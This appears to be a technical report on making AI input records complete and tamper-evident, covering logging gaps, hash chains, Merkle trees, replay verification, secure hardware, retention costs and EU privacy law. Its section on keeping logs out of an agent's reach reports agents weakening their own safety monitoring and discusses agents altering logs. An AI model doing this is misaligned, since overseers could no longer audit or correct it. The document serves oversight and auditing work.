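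The third pattern is the best fit for an input record because the text can have its own access controls and is not subject to the monitoring database's size limits. OpenTelemetry also advises running the upload code even for calls whose spans the monitoring system will discard. But its section on how to write the references is still a "TODO", so each team has to invent a method and document it for later readers of the record.

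The upload code may also change messages, for example to remove account numbers. If the spans record messages too, they should record the changed version. The model still receives the original, so a team that redacts its logs this way needs to keep an unredacted copy under tighter control to have an exact record.

### How gaps arise

Monitoring systems commonly save money by keeping the spans for only some of their traffic, which is called sampling. If a system keeps one task in ten at random, nine out of ten complaints will concern a task with no record. Sampling software often decides whether to keep a call's span as the call begins. The fields that OpenTelemetry specifies should be available at that point are the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port, none of which can be used to predict whether the answer will later hurt someone. A developer can detect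 sampling by comparing the number of records with the number of calls the host billed.

Size limits cause less obvious gaps. Monitoring products limit the length of a field, and OpenTelemetry permits logging software to filter or truncate messages and system instructions. The software can shorten each message without breaking the structure around it, so the record opens normally and may look complete. Many messages with exactly the same length, such as 4,096 characters, are a sign of truncation. Storing each message's original length and hash next to the text is a better safeguard.

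OpenTelemetry also has a field for retrieved documents, but it requires only each document's identifier and relevance score. If a developer records only these and leaves input message logging off, the log will show which documents the search found but not their text.

Attachments often go missing because the log stores a link or a file identifier instead of the file. The link works during testing, then stops working when the application deletes its uploads. A team can catch this early by opening a few records on a computer with no access to the live application and checking that every file is there.

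Logging too early is harder to notice because the record looks like a normal request. To detect it, the developer can capture the network traffic for one test call and compare it with the log line by line. This check is worth repeating after every update to the programming library or the gateway, since either can start changing requests even if the application's code stays the same.

### A test with token counts

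A developer can catch many of these gaps with little effort by comparing token counts. They send a known input, rebuild the request from the log, and compare its token count with the one the host reports for the actual call.

The token count has to include what the host adds. In Anthropic's examples, its counting service returns 14 tokens for a request with the system prompt "You are a scientist" and the message "Hello, Claude", and 403 for a question about the weather with one tool definition. Of those 403 tokens, 286 are tool instructions and the other 117 cover the question, the definition and the formatting. OpenAI has a similar service, which includes the tokens that mark roles and message boundaries. Software that counts tokens on the developer's own computer works for plain text but can miss these markers, so its total may differ from the host's even when the log is complete.

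Suppose a developer tests the bank's chatbot on Claude Opus 5.5, with document search turned off so that the retrieved passages do not vary. The developer asks a short question in one new conversation, then asks the same question followed by a fixed 1,000-token passage in another. All the numbers except the 286 tokens are invented.

| | Short question | Question and passage |
|---|---|---|
| Host's count for the actual call | 2,450 | 3,450 |
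| Count for the request rebuilt from the log | 1,950 | 2,200 |
| Gap | 500 | 1,250 |

The host's count rises by 1,000 between the two calls, so the application probably sent the whole passage. The count from the log rises by only 250, which means the logging software cut off 750 tokens. That leaves a gap of 500 tokens in both calls. The developer finds that nobody had set the software to record tool definitions. Adding the definitions to the rebuilt request raises its count by 500, of which 214 tokens are for the definitions and 286 are for Anthropic's tool instructions. After the developer also raises the length limit and repeats the calls, the totals agree. A difference of a few tokens would not be a concern, since Anthropic described its counts as estimates in May 2026.

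If the host's count had also risen by only 250, the fault would have been more serious, because the application or the host would have cut the passage before the model received it.

Developers can easily take the wrong token count from the host's response. Anthropic divides the input into new tokens, tokens it has just saved for reuse, and tokens it has reused from earlier. *Method*, a reference page for Anthropic's Ruby library, explains that the total is the sum of all three. In the sample response in *Crear un mensaje*, these are 2,095, 2,051 and 2,051, for a total of 6,197. The field called "input tokens" contains only about a third of that, while OpenTelemetry's field with nearly the same name should contain the full total. Agent logs can also lead developers to overcount, because several logged messages can come from one call and repeat its token counts. In Anthropic's example, there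 are four such messages, so adding up their counts would give four times the real number.

The count must also use the model that answered. According to Anthropic, the same prompt has roughly 30% more tokens for Claude Fable 5 than for models before Claude Opus 4.7, which split text differently. The test doesn't work for every request, because Anthropic's counting service rejects nearly all the tools that run on Anthropic's servers and any image or document sent as a link or file identifier. For images and documents, the developer can avoid this by putting the file itself in the request.

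A match between the two counts is weaker evidence than a gap, since different inputs can have the same count. If the log contained the bank's new 60-day rule and the model had received the old 30-day one, the totals would probably be identical. Two photographs of the same dimensions will normally have the same count whatever they show, and an extra message can offset a missing passage of similar length. A match also doesn't prove that the host added nothing. In May 2026, Anthropic stated that it did not bill customers for tokens that it added for "system optimizations", so the billed count could leave some of them out. Anthropic does bill for the tool instructions, but its counting service also includes them, so the totals would still agree if Anthropic rewrote those instructions at the same length.

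## Showing that the record is complete and unaltered

Token counts help a developer find faults in a log, but they won't persuade someone who distrusts the company that keeps it. Suppose the customer from the earlier example sues, and the bank produces its record of the October call. The customer's lawyer could object that an employee edited the record after the complaint, or suspect that the bank withheld other records, such as one of a call in which the chatbot gave the right deadline. Even if nobody edited or withheld anything, the software could have saved something other than what the model received.

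Hashes and outside timestamps can show that a record has not changed, and independent counts can reveal that records are missing. Showing that a record matches what the model received is much harder and takes evidence from the model or the machine that ran it.

### Hash chains

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns data of any length into a 32-byte hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. But a hash stored next to a record gives little protection, because whoever edits the record can replace the hash too. Hashing each record separately also doesn't show whether someone has deleted a record along with its hash.

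The software links the entries in a hash chain by calculating each entry's hash from both its content and the previous entry's hash. The table shows three entries from the bank's log, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer asks about the 2 September payment | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Retrieved passage: 30-day deadline | a41c | 7be2 |
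| 3 | Answer: the deadline has passed | 7be2 | 19d5 |

Suppose an employee changes entry 2 to a 60-day deadline, so that the model seems to have ignored the correct rule. The new content produces the hash c806, which does not match the stored 7be2. If the employee replaces the stored hash with c806, entry 3 no longer matches, because it still lists 7be2 as the previous hash. Correcting that changes entry 3's own hash from 19d5 to e37f. The chain is then consistent again, and nobody with only the bank's copy could detect the edit.

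An auditor who had kept the old final hash, 19d5, would notice the change. A computer can quickly recalculate even a long chain, so the protection depends on giving the latest hash to someone the editor can't influence. Ojewale and colleagues want entries to be tamper-evident or read-only both within one organisation's trail and across the linked trails of different organisations. If the bank and the model host regularly stored each other's latest hash, each could detect changes to the other's old entries.

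### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a long chain takes a lot of data. To connect the first of 1,048,576 records to the final hash, the bank would have to provide all the later records, or at least their hashes, which total about 33.6 megabytes.

A Merkle tree needs far less. With four records, the software hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together, hashes c and d together, and hashes those two results to get a single value called the root:

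root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that the third record belongs to the log, the bank provides that record along with d and H(a, b). The auditor hashes the record to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a, b), and compares the answer with the root. The auditor never receives the other three records, but someone can sometimes guess short personal details from a hash.

The same procedure works for 1,048,576 records. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so the twentieth round leaves only the root, because 1,048,576 is 2 to the power of 20. A proof for one record contains one neighbouring hash from each round, which makes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds one more hash to the proof. A similar short proof can show that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order, with new records only at the end.

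Hashing takes little time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that using a Merkle tree to commit to all the intermediate values of one model run took 5.8 milliseconds, and that producing a proof for one part took 0.007 milliseconds on average. An ordinary input record is probably much smaller than that set of values.

### Signatures and outside timestamps

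The bank can sign the root with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the bank's key signed that exact root, so the bank can't easily disown it later. But the bank could also rewrite its log and sign a new root. The signature shows which log the bank vouches for, but it exposes a rewrite only if someone outside the bank has the earlier signed root. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes the same objection to signed receipts from model hosts, since they come from the party whose honesty is in question.

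To date the records, the bank sends the root to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time from its own clock, signs the root and time together, and returns the result. The service receives only the root, so it learns nothing about the customers. The timestamp proves that the root, and therefore every record under it, existed by that time, but it doesn't show when the recorded events took place.

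If the bank obtained a timestamp at 10:00 on 14 October, it could show that its record of the 09:42 call existed before the customer complained. An employee could still have changed the record in the 18 minutes before the timestamp. If the bank obtains a timestamp every hour, it needs only 24 a day, however many calls it handles, and nobody has more than an hour to alter a record unnoticed. Anyone relying on the timestamp has to trust the timestamping service's clock and the security of its key. The bank can reduce that dependence by using two services or by publishing each root.

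These checks cannot detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it. If the bank's application had logged the 60-day rule at 09:42 but the model had received the 30-day rule, the hashes, signature and timestamp would still pass every check.

### Finding missing records

Deleting an entry from the middle of a hash chain breaks it, but deleting the last entry does not. Without entry 3, the two remaining entries in the bank's example still form a valid chain. Signing the number of entries along with the latest hash solves this if an outside party keeps a copy. A call that the software never logged is harder to detect because it never affected the chain or the count.

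Sequence numbers reveal some of these omissions. The application gives each call the next number before sending it, and logs the request and the response separately. If the application crashes while waiting, the log has a request without a response. If the application also logs the last number used at regular intervals, perhaps once a minute, a reader can tell an hour with no calls from an hour in which the logging software failed.

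The numbers cover only calls that pass through the code that assigns them, so the bank also needs a count from the host. Suppose the application issues numbers 1 to 10,000 one day and the log has 9,988 records, so twelve numbered calls are missing. If the host's bill for that day lists 10,030 calls, another 30 went out without a number. The programming library may have retried failed requests, or another program may have used the bank's account. The host charges for each call, so it has little reason to undercount, although its bill may leave out failed requests. Comparing the host's response identifiers with those in the log one by one is better than comparing totals, because a duplicate record can offset a missing one.

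Customers could also help check that the record is complete if the application gave them a receipt with the hash of the record for each answer. If the bank later denied that a call took place, the customer could present the receipt and ask for the matching record and its Merkle proof. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a similar receipt from the host, which commits the host to the scores behind the model's choices without revealing them. The host can delete the underlying data after a set period if the user doesn't ask for an audit.

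### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands on the computer where its log is stored may be able to change or delete that log. It could do this without intending to conceal anything, for instance while freeing disk space or removing code that causes an error. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

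The scaffolding should send each entry directly to separate storage, using an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The agent should have no access to that account's password, the signing key or the settings that turn logging on and off. The same restrictions make sense for people, since an engineer responsible for a faulty chatbot has a motive to alter its records.

The developer also has to decide what the agent does when the log storage is unavailable. The agent can stop, which interrupts the service, or it can continue while log entries wait on a computer where it may be able to alter them. Stopping is the better choice for an agent that can spend a customer's money. A chatbot that only answers questions could reasonably continue for a short time.

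### Why the same input can produce different outputs

An investigator can test whether a record matches what the model received by replaying it, which means running the recorded input through the same model and checking whether the recorded behaviour recurs. If the bank's record contained the 60-day rule but the model had answered that the limit was 30 days, a replay would probably produce a different answer and expose the error. However, replaying a correct record can also produce a different answer, so a different answer does not prove that the record is wrong.

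Part of the variation in output is deliberate, because software normally chooses each token partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always chooses the token with the highest score, so in theory the same input gives the same output every time.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test of whether a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. Researchers asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens in each answer. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

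The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in many different orders and got 102 different totals.

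The order of additions varies because the host processes different numbers of requests together, and the software divides up its additions differently for small and large groups. The scores for one person's request therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one scores higher, and everything after it can then differ. People often attribute the varying order to parallel processors finishing at unpredictable times, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times, it got exactly the same result each time.

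*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors could also significantly change a model's responses. The effect was especially strong in models that write out their reasoning, where a small early difference can lead to a different line of argument.

Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the size of the group, and all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of this fix for SGLang, a program for running models. SGLang also lets the user set a seed, a number that determines the random choices, so that runs can repeat at higher temperatures. But the host has to use this mode for the original call, because an investigator can't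 add it afterwards.

Without it, a word-for-word comparison is a poor test. The most common Feynman answer appeared in fewer than 8% of runs, so a replay would usually not match the original output even if the input was identical.

### Checking an output despite the variation

Token-DiFR, a method from *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem by checking the recorded answer instead of generating a new one. The verifier gives the model the input and the recorded answer. For each token in that answer, the verifier calculates what the model would have chosen given the input and the recorded tokens before it, so one early difference doesn't make the rest of the comparison useless.

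The method works with a common way of choosing tokens, in which software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. If the verifier has the seed, it can reproduce those random numbers. It then measures how far the recorded token falls short of the winner:

gap = highest total − total of the recorded token

where total = score + temperature × random number

The gap is zero when the verifier would have picked the recorded token. It is very small when rounding changed which of two nearly tied tokens was picked, as presumably happened with Feynman's birthplace. Large gaps occasionally occur in honest runs too, so Token-DiFR averages the gaps over many tokens.

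Karvonen and colleagues tested three downloadable models on 2,000 prompts, and more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When the host had secretly compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to save money, the method distinguished the compressed model's output from honest output almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With the largest model on mixed hardware, the standard measure could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. The bank limits its chatbot's answers to 400 tokens, so one answer might reveal a major change but probably not a minor one.

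These controlled tests changed the model or its settings but not the input, so a smaller study in the same paper is more relevant to input records. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B. They used temperature zero, so the verifier didn't need a seed. Outputs from three hosts diverged more from the reference version than the others did, and two of those hosts turned out to use an older chat template with an older system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably explains much of the divergence, though they did not separate it from other causes. The study suggests that outputs can reveal differences in the model's input that would not appear in the user's own log.

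However, replay can't show that the recorded input is exact. A record that omitted something as irrelevant as the houseplant note in Hagar's experiment could easily pass. The test works best when the disputed text would have changed the answer, as the bank's deadline would have.

A host can collect more sensitive evidence during the call by saving compressed samples of the model's intermediate values. Activation-DiFR, a method also developed by Karvonen and colleagues, does this and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression of the model. Because the intermediate values depend on all the preceding text, they should also reveal some changes to the input that don't change the answer. But a dishonest host could run an invented conversation through the model and save the resulting values, so a match between the text and the values doesn't prove that the conversation took place.

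Both methods require the model's weights. A host can use them on its own service, and anyone can use them on a downloadable model, but the bank can't use them to check a closed model. The bank can only send the recorded request to the host repeatedly and count how often the answer recurs, if the host still offers that version. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a compromise for proprietary models. The host saves hashes of the intermediate values between blocks of layers, and the client picks a block for secure hardware to recalculate.

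### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Secure hardware can provide more direct evidence by signing a statement about the input while the model is processing it. The processor runs the model in an isolated area of memory that the host's staff and other software should not be able to read or change. It hashes the software during loading and signs that hash with a key that the chip maker has certified. This signed statement is called an attestation. If the software in the isolated area also hashes the input and output, the attestation can include those hashes.

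An auditor checks the signature, compares the software's hash with that of a published version, and compares the input's hash with the record. The software has to hash the final sequence of tokens, after the host has applied its template and made any cuts, for this check to cover the received input. If it hashes the request on arrival, the statement covers only the assembled input. The auditor also has to inspect the published software, since faulty code can still produce a valid attestation. A host can also withhold the statement for an embarrassing call, so the secure software should number the calls so that a missing statement leaves a gap.

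A cryptographic proof does not depend on the chip. The host publishes a commitment to its model, a short value that fixes the model's contents without revealing them. For each response, the host then produces a mathematical proof that this model generated it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one such system, FlashProve, which is open source (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026).

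Song's FlashProve-Next extends the proof to hidden system prompts, hidden reasoning and text that the host injects. In a test with a small model, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 manipulated ones, including one with a changed system prompt and one with a shortened context. But the proof can't replace an input record, because it would show the bank only that the host had used the system prompt it committed to, not what that prompt said.

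FlashProve-Next checks the hidden prompt directly but checks only random samples of the computation, so at the default settings a host could replace almost half of the generated tokens and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes about 6.6 times as much computation. The first version doesn't cover summaries that another model writes during compaction, and it can't establish that a tool's result was true. For agents, *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single proof for the whole transcript. For one run of a coding assistant, that proof took 99.74 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check.

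The table compares the overhead of these methods and whom an auditor has to trust. The figures come from different models and hardware, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

| Method | Cost | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable inference and exact replay | Average slowdown of 34% for LMSYS; 26 seconds became 42 in Thinking Machines Lab's test | Whoever runs the replay |
| Token-DiFR | No extra work during the call; later, one pass through the model for each answer checked | Whoever runs the check, and the source of the reference model |
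| Secure hardware | 2.9% less output with 64 requests at once, 15.4% less with one, in measurements that Song cites | The chip maker, and whoever inspected the software |
| Cryptographic proof | 70 to 95 times normal computing for FlashProve, according to Pogorelec; about 103 times in Song's test | The cryptography and the checking software, but not the host |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compared published proof systems and found that they take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. At those rates, a 400-token answer would take between 8 seconds and 6 minutes to prove. Song suggests proving a random 1% of responses, which would still use about as much computing as generating all the responses. Sampling might deter a host from cheating routinely, but the disputed call would probably not be in the sample.

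For an input record, secure hardware currently seems the best trade-off, because it can attest to the received input itself and slows the service only modestly. The bank can't add secure hardware to someone else's servers, so it would need a host that offers it and hashes the input at the right stage. Hash chains, outside timestamps and call counts need much less cooperation, and the bank could start using them immediately.

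## Storage cost, privacy and how long to keep the record

Each time an agent calls the model, it resends the conversation so far. The cost of storing a record of these inputs therefore depends mainly on whether the software saves every repetition.

### The arithmetic for one agent

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens, adds 2,000 at each step and makes 100 calls. Its first input is 10,000 tokens long and its last is 208,000, so the total is:

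100 × (10,000 + 208,000) ÷ 2 = 10.9 million tokens

Storing every input in full takes about 44 megabytes, at about 4 bytes per token. The last input contains everything in the earlier ones, so storing each distinct piece once takes 208,000 tokens, or about 0.8 megabytes, which is 52 times less.

The software hashes each message, tool result or other piece and saves it only if the hash is new. The record of a call is then an ordered list of hashes. Storing the full list for each of the 100 calls would add about 0.16 megabytes, a fifth of the size of the text, so each list should refer to the previous call's list and give only the changes.

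The table scales this up to a million runs a day, with the company deleting each record after six months (183 days). It uses the rates in Cloudflare's *R2 pricing*, which are $0.015 per gigabyte per month for storage and $4.50 per million writes.

| | Every input in full | Each piece once |
|---|---|---|
| Text from one run | 43.6 MB | 0.83 MB |
| Text held at any time | 7,979 TB | 152 TB |
| Storage, per month | $119,700 | $2,280 |
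| Writes, per month, with a file for each call | $13,500 | $13,500 |
| Writes, per month, with a file for each run | $135 | $135 |

Even the wasteful method of storing every input in full is cheap compared with running the model. If the host charged only ten cents per million input tokens, these runs would cost $1.09 million a day, and storage would add less than half a percent.

When the software stores each piece only once, writing a separate file for each call costs about six times as much as the storage. A whole run can safely go in one file if a separate service that the agent can't access receives each entry immediately and writes the files in batches.

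### When the saving shrinks

Compaction reduces the saving because each summary is new text and the inputs that follow it are shorter. Suppose the same agent compacts its conversation after every 20 calls, keeping the opening 10,000 tokens and replacing the rest with a 4,000-token summary. Including the calls that write the summaries, the inputs total about 3.4 million tokens, of which 224,000 are distinct. Storing each piece once therefore reduces storage by a factor of 15, compared with 52 without compaction, although the amount stored is only 8% larger. An application that rewrites the whole context for every call would save almost nothing.

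When a small part of a large piece changes, the whole piece has to be stored again. If the opening 10,000 tokens are a single system prompt that includes the current time, every call adds a new version, and the distinct text rises to 1.2 million tokens. Storing the time as a separate piece avoids this duplication.

Images take up far more space than text. A 500-kilobyte screenshot takes as much space as about 125,000 tokens of text. An agent that takes a new screenshot at each of 100 steps produces 50 megabytes of images per run, even if the software stores each one only once. That is more than the run's text takes up when every repetition is stored. At a million runs a day, storing the screenshots would cost about $137,000 a month. An hour of video at 5 megabits per second takes 2.25 gigabytes, as much as the distinct text from 2,700 runs. A company that can't afford to keep such files for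 six months could keep the resized copies that the model received and delete the originals sooner, but it would lose the evidence of what the resizing removed.

Cheaper storage classes have conditions that suit large files better than small ones. AWS's *Amazon S3* price page lists a minimum billable size of 128 kilobytes for several of them. A 2,000-token piece of text is about 8 kilobytes, so a company would pay for 16 times its size. The archive classes also have minimum storage periods of 90 or 180 days. A company can delete a record earlier, for example when a customer asks it to, but it still pays for the remaining days.

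Monitoring services usually cost much more per gigabyte than plain storage because they index the text and keep it on fast disks so that engineers can search it within seconds. An investigator rarely needs to search the full text of every call that quickly. OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in plain storage and only a reference to it in the monitoring service, which avoids most of this cost.

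### What EU data protection law asks

The main argument against keeping everything is privacy. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages. The assembled input can reveal more than the transcript, because it also includes stored memories, retrieved files and tool results. The two-page card statement in the bank's example might show a pharmacy bill, union dues and a church donation. EU law gives special protection to information about health, union membership and religion. When an agent reads an inbox, its input also includes messages from people who don't know the agent exists.

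The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has three rules that bear directly on an input record. One is data minimisation, which means that a company may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Investigating complaints about the chatbot's answers can justify keeping complete inputs, because nobody knows beforehand which part will explain a complaint. The chance that the data might be useful one day is a weaker reason. The conflict between minimising data and keeping a complete record is easier to resolve earlier, when the application builds the request. If the bank's application sent the model only the disputed payment instead of the whole statement, the record would be complete and contain much less about the customer.

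Storage limitation lets a company keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The company therefore needs a reason for the period it chooses, such as how long customers usually take to notice a mistake. Removing names at the end of that period is rarely enough, since a conversation about someone's employer, street and divorce still identifies them. However, some faults are discovered only after years, which is a reason to keep the complete record longer.

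The right to erasure lets people ask a company to delete their data in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. The company normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or if the law requires it to keep the data. For example, the AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. A legal duty like this justifies keeping only the data it covers.

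Storing each piece once makes erasure easier. In the agent example, a piece appears in about 50 inputs on average, but the company has to find and delete only one copy. If two customers' records share a piece, though, deleting it for one of them damages the other's record. Sharing only system prompts and tool definitions between customers is safer. This adds little storage, since the opening 10,000 tokens make up less than 5% of the distinct text.

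### How long model hosts keep inputs

A bank that keeps no record of its own might hope to get one from the host. The table gives hosts' usual retention periods, according to OpenAI, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Covered Models*, Google's *Abuse monitoring*, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

| Service | How long the host keeps inputs and outputs | Main exceptions |
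|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's programming interface | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting misuse | Stored conversations and files stay until someone deletes them |
| Anthropic's programming interface | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if safety software flags the content |
| Anthropic's Covered Models, including Claude Fable 5.2 | At least 30 days | Longer for a safety investigation or legal duty |
| Google's Gemini programming interface | 55 days | Staff may review flagged content |
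| OpenAI's flagship models on Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | None if OpenAI approves zero data retention for that project |

Anthropic's pages differ on the second row. *API and data retention* describes prompts and outputs as "not retained by default", except for Covered Models. A developer who relies on a host's copy should therefore ask which rule applies to their account.

The customer in the bank example got the wrong answer on 14 October. A host that deletes after 30 days would have no copy after 13 November, and one that deletes after 55 days would have none after 8 December. If the customer complained to the bank first and sued after Christmas, both copies would be gone. Hosts also keep these logs mainly to catch misuse, and a customer's right to a copy depends on the contract.

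Records of a single task can disappear at different times. An agent running on OpenAI's servers may leave a temporary workspace that is deleted when it expires, messages that are logged for 30 days, and uploaded files with no end date. Google Cloud keeps the queries its models send to Google Search for up to three days, and developers can't turn this off. Anthropic offers business customers a service for retrieving employees' activity, including Claude Code sessions on their own computers, and stores those transcripts for six years by default.

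### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention, the host keeps no prompts or outputs after processing them. OpenAI and Anthropic require customers to apply for it, and neither offers it on consumer plans.

Providers still keep some data under zero data retention agreements. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Some features need storage to work. Anthropic's code execution, for instance, keeps data for up to 30 days. Anthropic's servers generally accept requests that use such features without warning that the agreement does not cover them. Approval also does not always carry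 over between companies. A customer with zero data retention at OpenAI has to apply again to use the same models through Google Cloud.

A zero data retention agreement limits only the host's copy. The bank can still keep complete records itself, and it has more reason to under such an agreement because nobody else could supply them.

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention by default for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt until one works. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that customers would dislike the change. OpenAI responded in August with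 a system called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's software looks for patterns across a customer's requests and gives OpenAI's staff the type of risk but not the text, which stays on the customer's servers or under encryption keys that only the customer holds.

In September, Anthropic announced a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, in which customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and pay for the storage. OpenAI and Anthropic now largely agree that someone has to keep the text for a while, but that it need not be the host. Zero data retention is still not guaranteed, because OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it for a particular model and customer after written notice.

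Customers who use these systems will store a lot of input data anyway. Both companies designed the systems to detect misuse, so a developer should check that the stored data are readable and complete before using them as an input record.

### Tiers and holds

A company can keep different kinds of data for different periods. For business customers, Anthropic deletes ordinary inputs and outputs within 30 days, keeps flagged ones for up to two years, keeps data submitted as feedback for five years, and keeps the safety scores of flagged chats for up to seven. One weakness is that a score can outlast the text it describes by five years, so nobody could check an old score against the conversation if a customer disputed it.

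A company with an input record could similarly keep complete inputs for a few months and versions, times and approvals for longer. After deleting the text, the bank could still establish that its chatbot used version 7 of the disputes policy in October and count the affected calls, but it could no longer tell what any one customer had asked.

When someone reports a problem, the company should stop the automatic deletion of the relevant records, including the disputed call, the rest of the conversation and, for an agent, any calls by subagents. It may also need to keep other customers' calls that used the same system prompt or document, because it can't tell from a single call how widespread a fault was. The hold only works if the report arrives before the records are deleted. If the bank's customer learned of the deadline extension from a letter on 20 November, 37 days after the chat, a record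 kept for 30 days would already be gone. The ordinary retention period should therefore be longer than people usually take to discover the harm.

*Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026), a law firm's guidance, recommends testing whether the company can preserve selected records without keeping every interaction. It also notes that the absence of a record is not a failure in itself. The problem arises when a company can't explain whether it excluded the information on purpose, deleted it on schedule, couldn't get it from a supplier or lost it despite a duty to keep it. A short entry with the date of each deletion and the rule that applied would provide that explanation without retaining the text.

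### Access and Anthropic's 2025 postmortem

Keeping a record and letting people read it are separate decisions. Under its rules for Covered Models, Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days but by default lets no employee read them. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when safety software flags a conversation, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. A bank could let engineers search times, versions and error codes freely but require a case number and a second person's approval to open a customer's text.

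Tight limits on access have a drawback, as Anthropic found in 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a postmortem that Anthropic published on 17 September, after users complained about worse answers in August and early September. Three separate faults overlapped. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window, and another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

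Anthropic's privacy controls made the faults harder to diagnose, according to the company's explanation, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, a blog post about the postmortem. The controls limited how and when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine the problematic conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults. By 12 September, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the causes and put mitigations in place.

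Privacy was only part of the problem. Anthropic's tests also missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and three overlapping faults would have been confusing even with full access to conversations. A procedure agreed in advance that lets a few people quickly open a limited sample of affected conversations would be a better remedy than letting engineers read everything, which the postmortem does not justify. An easy way for users to submit a bad answer for inspection would also help.

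### Redaction and keyed hashes

Redaction removes names, account numbers and other sensitive details from the stored text. It makes a leak less harmful, but it also makes exact replay impossible, because the model would receive different tokens than it did originally.

Replacing details in the record sometimes changes the model's answer in a replay. Suppose the bank's logging software replaces every date in an uploaded statement with the word "DATE". The model originally calculated that 42 days had passed since 2 September. In a replay, it has no date and will probably ask for one, so the investigator learns nothing about the original answer. A realistic false date can be worse. If the software substitutes 20 September, only 24 days have passed and the payment falls within the old 30-day limit, so the model would correctly give the opposite answer. Even a seemingly harmless substitution,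 such as a different surname, can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model chooses.

Some software replaces a sensitive number with its hash, so that investigators can tell when two records concern the same person without learning the number. A plain hash does not protect a short number. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and an ordinary computer can calculate at least ten million SHA-256 hashes a second. Someone with a stolen log could hash every possible number in about 100 seconds and look for a match:

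1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100 seconds

Adding a random value to each number before hashing doesn't help much if the log stores that value next to the hash, because an attacker can include it in every guess. The hash needs a secret key that the company keeps somewhere else. A keyed hash, such as the standard method HMAC, combines the number with this key, so an attacker who has only the log can't test any guesses. Investigators can still link the records, because the same number produces the same result under the same key. But anyone who obtains the key can repeat the billion guesses, so the GDPR still treats these records as personal data while the company holds the key.

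The same weakness affects hashes used to detect tampering. If a customer's whole message was "yes" or a date of birth, an auditor who received only its hash could guess it. The bank can prevent this by adding a separate random value to each piece of the input before hashing it, and storing the value with the piece. It can then replace a message with its hash in the auditor's copy. The auditor can use the Merkle tree to confirm that the rest of the input is unaltered, but can't guess the missing message.

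### Deleting a key instead of a record

Erasing data is awkward in a log that nobody should be able to change. Removing an entry breaks a hash chain, and copies may survive in backups that the company can't easily edit.

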